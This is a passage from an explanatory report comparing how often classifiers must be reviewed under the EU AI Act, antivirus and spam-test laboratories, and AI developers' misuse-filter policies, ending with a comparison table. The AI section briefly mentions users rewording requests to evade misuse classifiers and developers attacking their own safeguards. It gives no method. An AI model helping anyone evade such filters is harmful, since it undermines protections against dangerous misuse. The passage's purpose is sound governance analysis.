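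The Act has stricter requirements for handling opponents than most banking texts. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and explicitly names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. A provider that tested only on ordinary data would struggle to show that its system meets this requirement.

The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. A company that waits until then to start collecting test data will have no record of how its classifier's performance declines over time.

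### Antivirus and spam-filter laboratories

Buyers of antivirus products rely more on private laboratories than on any regulator, and these laboratories test on regular schedules. AV-TEST, in Germany, publishes results for home Windows products about every two months. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, tests products against live attacks from the web in two four-month runs a year. The British company Virus Bulletin tests email security products every quarter, using about 16 days of real mail.

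These tests use recent attacks, and the products can download their latest updates. The results therefore measure how well a maintained product performs, not how fast it would decline without maintenance. They can show that a vendor has kept up with known threats, which is useful to a buyer who has no test data.

AV-TEST gives up to six points each for protection, speed and usability, where usability mostly reflects false alarms. To be certified, a product needs at least ten of the 18 points, with at least one in each category. In principle, a product could pass with full marks for speed and usability and only one point for protection, so buyers should check the protection score itself.

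Virus Bulletin combines the two kinds of error in one number:

final score = percentage of spam caught − 5 × weighted false-positive rate.

A product needs a score of at least 98 to earn the award. If it catches 99.5% of spam and has a weighted false-positive rate of 0.2%, it scores 98.5 and can pass. If the false-positive rate is 0.4%, it scores 97.5 and fails, although it catches the same amount of spam. An operator could use a formula like this to decide in advance which results would lead it to adjust or retrain its classifier.

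Vendors generally know when the tests take place and can prepare for them. A laboratory also can't test against malware it hasn't obtained, so its tests leave out attacks that nobody has noticed yet. A good laboratory result is a reason to buy a product, but a large company should still test the product against the attacks that reach its own network.

### AI developers' misuse filters

Companies that develop AI models use classifiers to block requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making biological weapons. People who want that help try to word their requests to get past the classifiers. Several developers have published policies for checking these safeguards after release. The policies mostly call for checks when certain events occur.

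The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company, before releasing its more dangerous models, to attack its own safeguards, show that it could quickly find and fix new ways around them, and define a process for reviewing their performance at a reasonable frequency. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 provided for updating a model's safety case after release, using further attack tests and revised assumptions about threats. Neither policy set a specific interval. Such policies are weaker commitments than a law or a contract because developers can rewrite them whenever they like.

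Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if new evidence seriously undermines the earlier conclusions. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. That exception is reasonable for a report on what a model can do, but it is riskier for a misuse filter, because opponents can find a new way past an unchanged filter.

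California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. As with the banks' certificates in New York, the yearly requirement applies to a document. Developers still decide how often to run test attacks on a filter already in use.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Minimum interval | What else starts a review | Treatment of opponents |
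|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | One year for a review, which could affirm earlier work | Material changes; results outside the acceptable range | No specific provision |
| US banks, SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | None | Meaningful fall in performance; the scope of model changes affects timing | No specific provision; the 2021 statement on adapting criminals is withdrawn |
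| UK banks, SS1/23 | None in months; depends on the model's tier | Breached performance thresholds; accumulated small changes | No separate interval for models under attack |
| Canada, E-23 (from May 2027) | None in months; depends on the risk rating | Falling performance or a material change, which leads to a new rating | Not among the listed rating factors |
| New York, Part 504 | Yearly certificate; system updates at intervals based on risk | New laws and regulators' warnings; introduction of a system | Aims to detect money laundering; thresholds need ongoing analysis |
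| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | Yearly risk assessment and audit; accuracy figures every six months | New functions with a critical impact on risk | Assessment must cover intentional manipulation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yearly review recommended by Ofcom | Significant change to the service or to Ofcom's account of the risks | Covers criminal use of the service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | None; continuous monitoring under a plan | Substantial modification; serious incident | Must resist poisoned data and deliberate evasion |
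| Antivirus and spam-filter laboratories | Two months to half a year, by the laboratory's calendar | Usually nothing | Tests use recent real attacks |
| AI developers' misuse filters | Usually none; six months for some reports under the EU code | New ways round the safeguards; evidence that undermines earlier conclusions | Central; developers attack their own filters |
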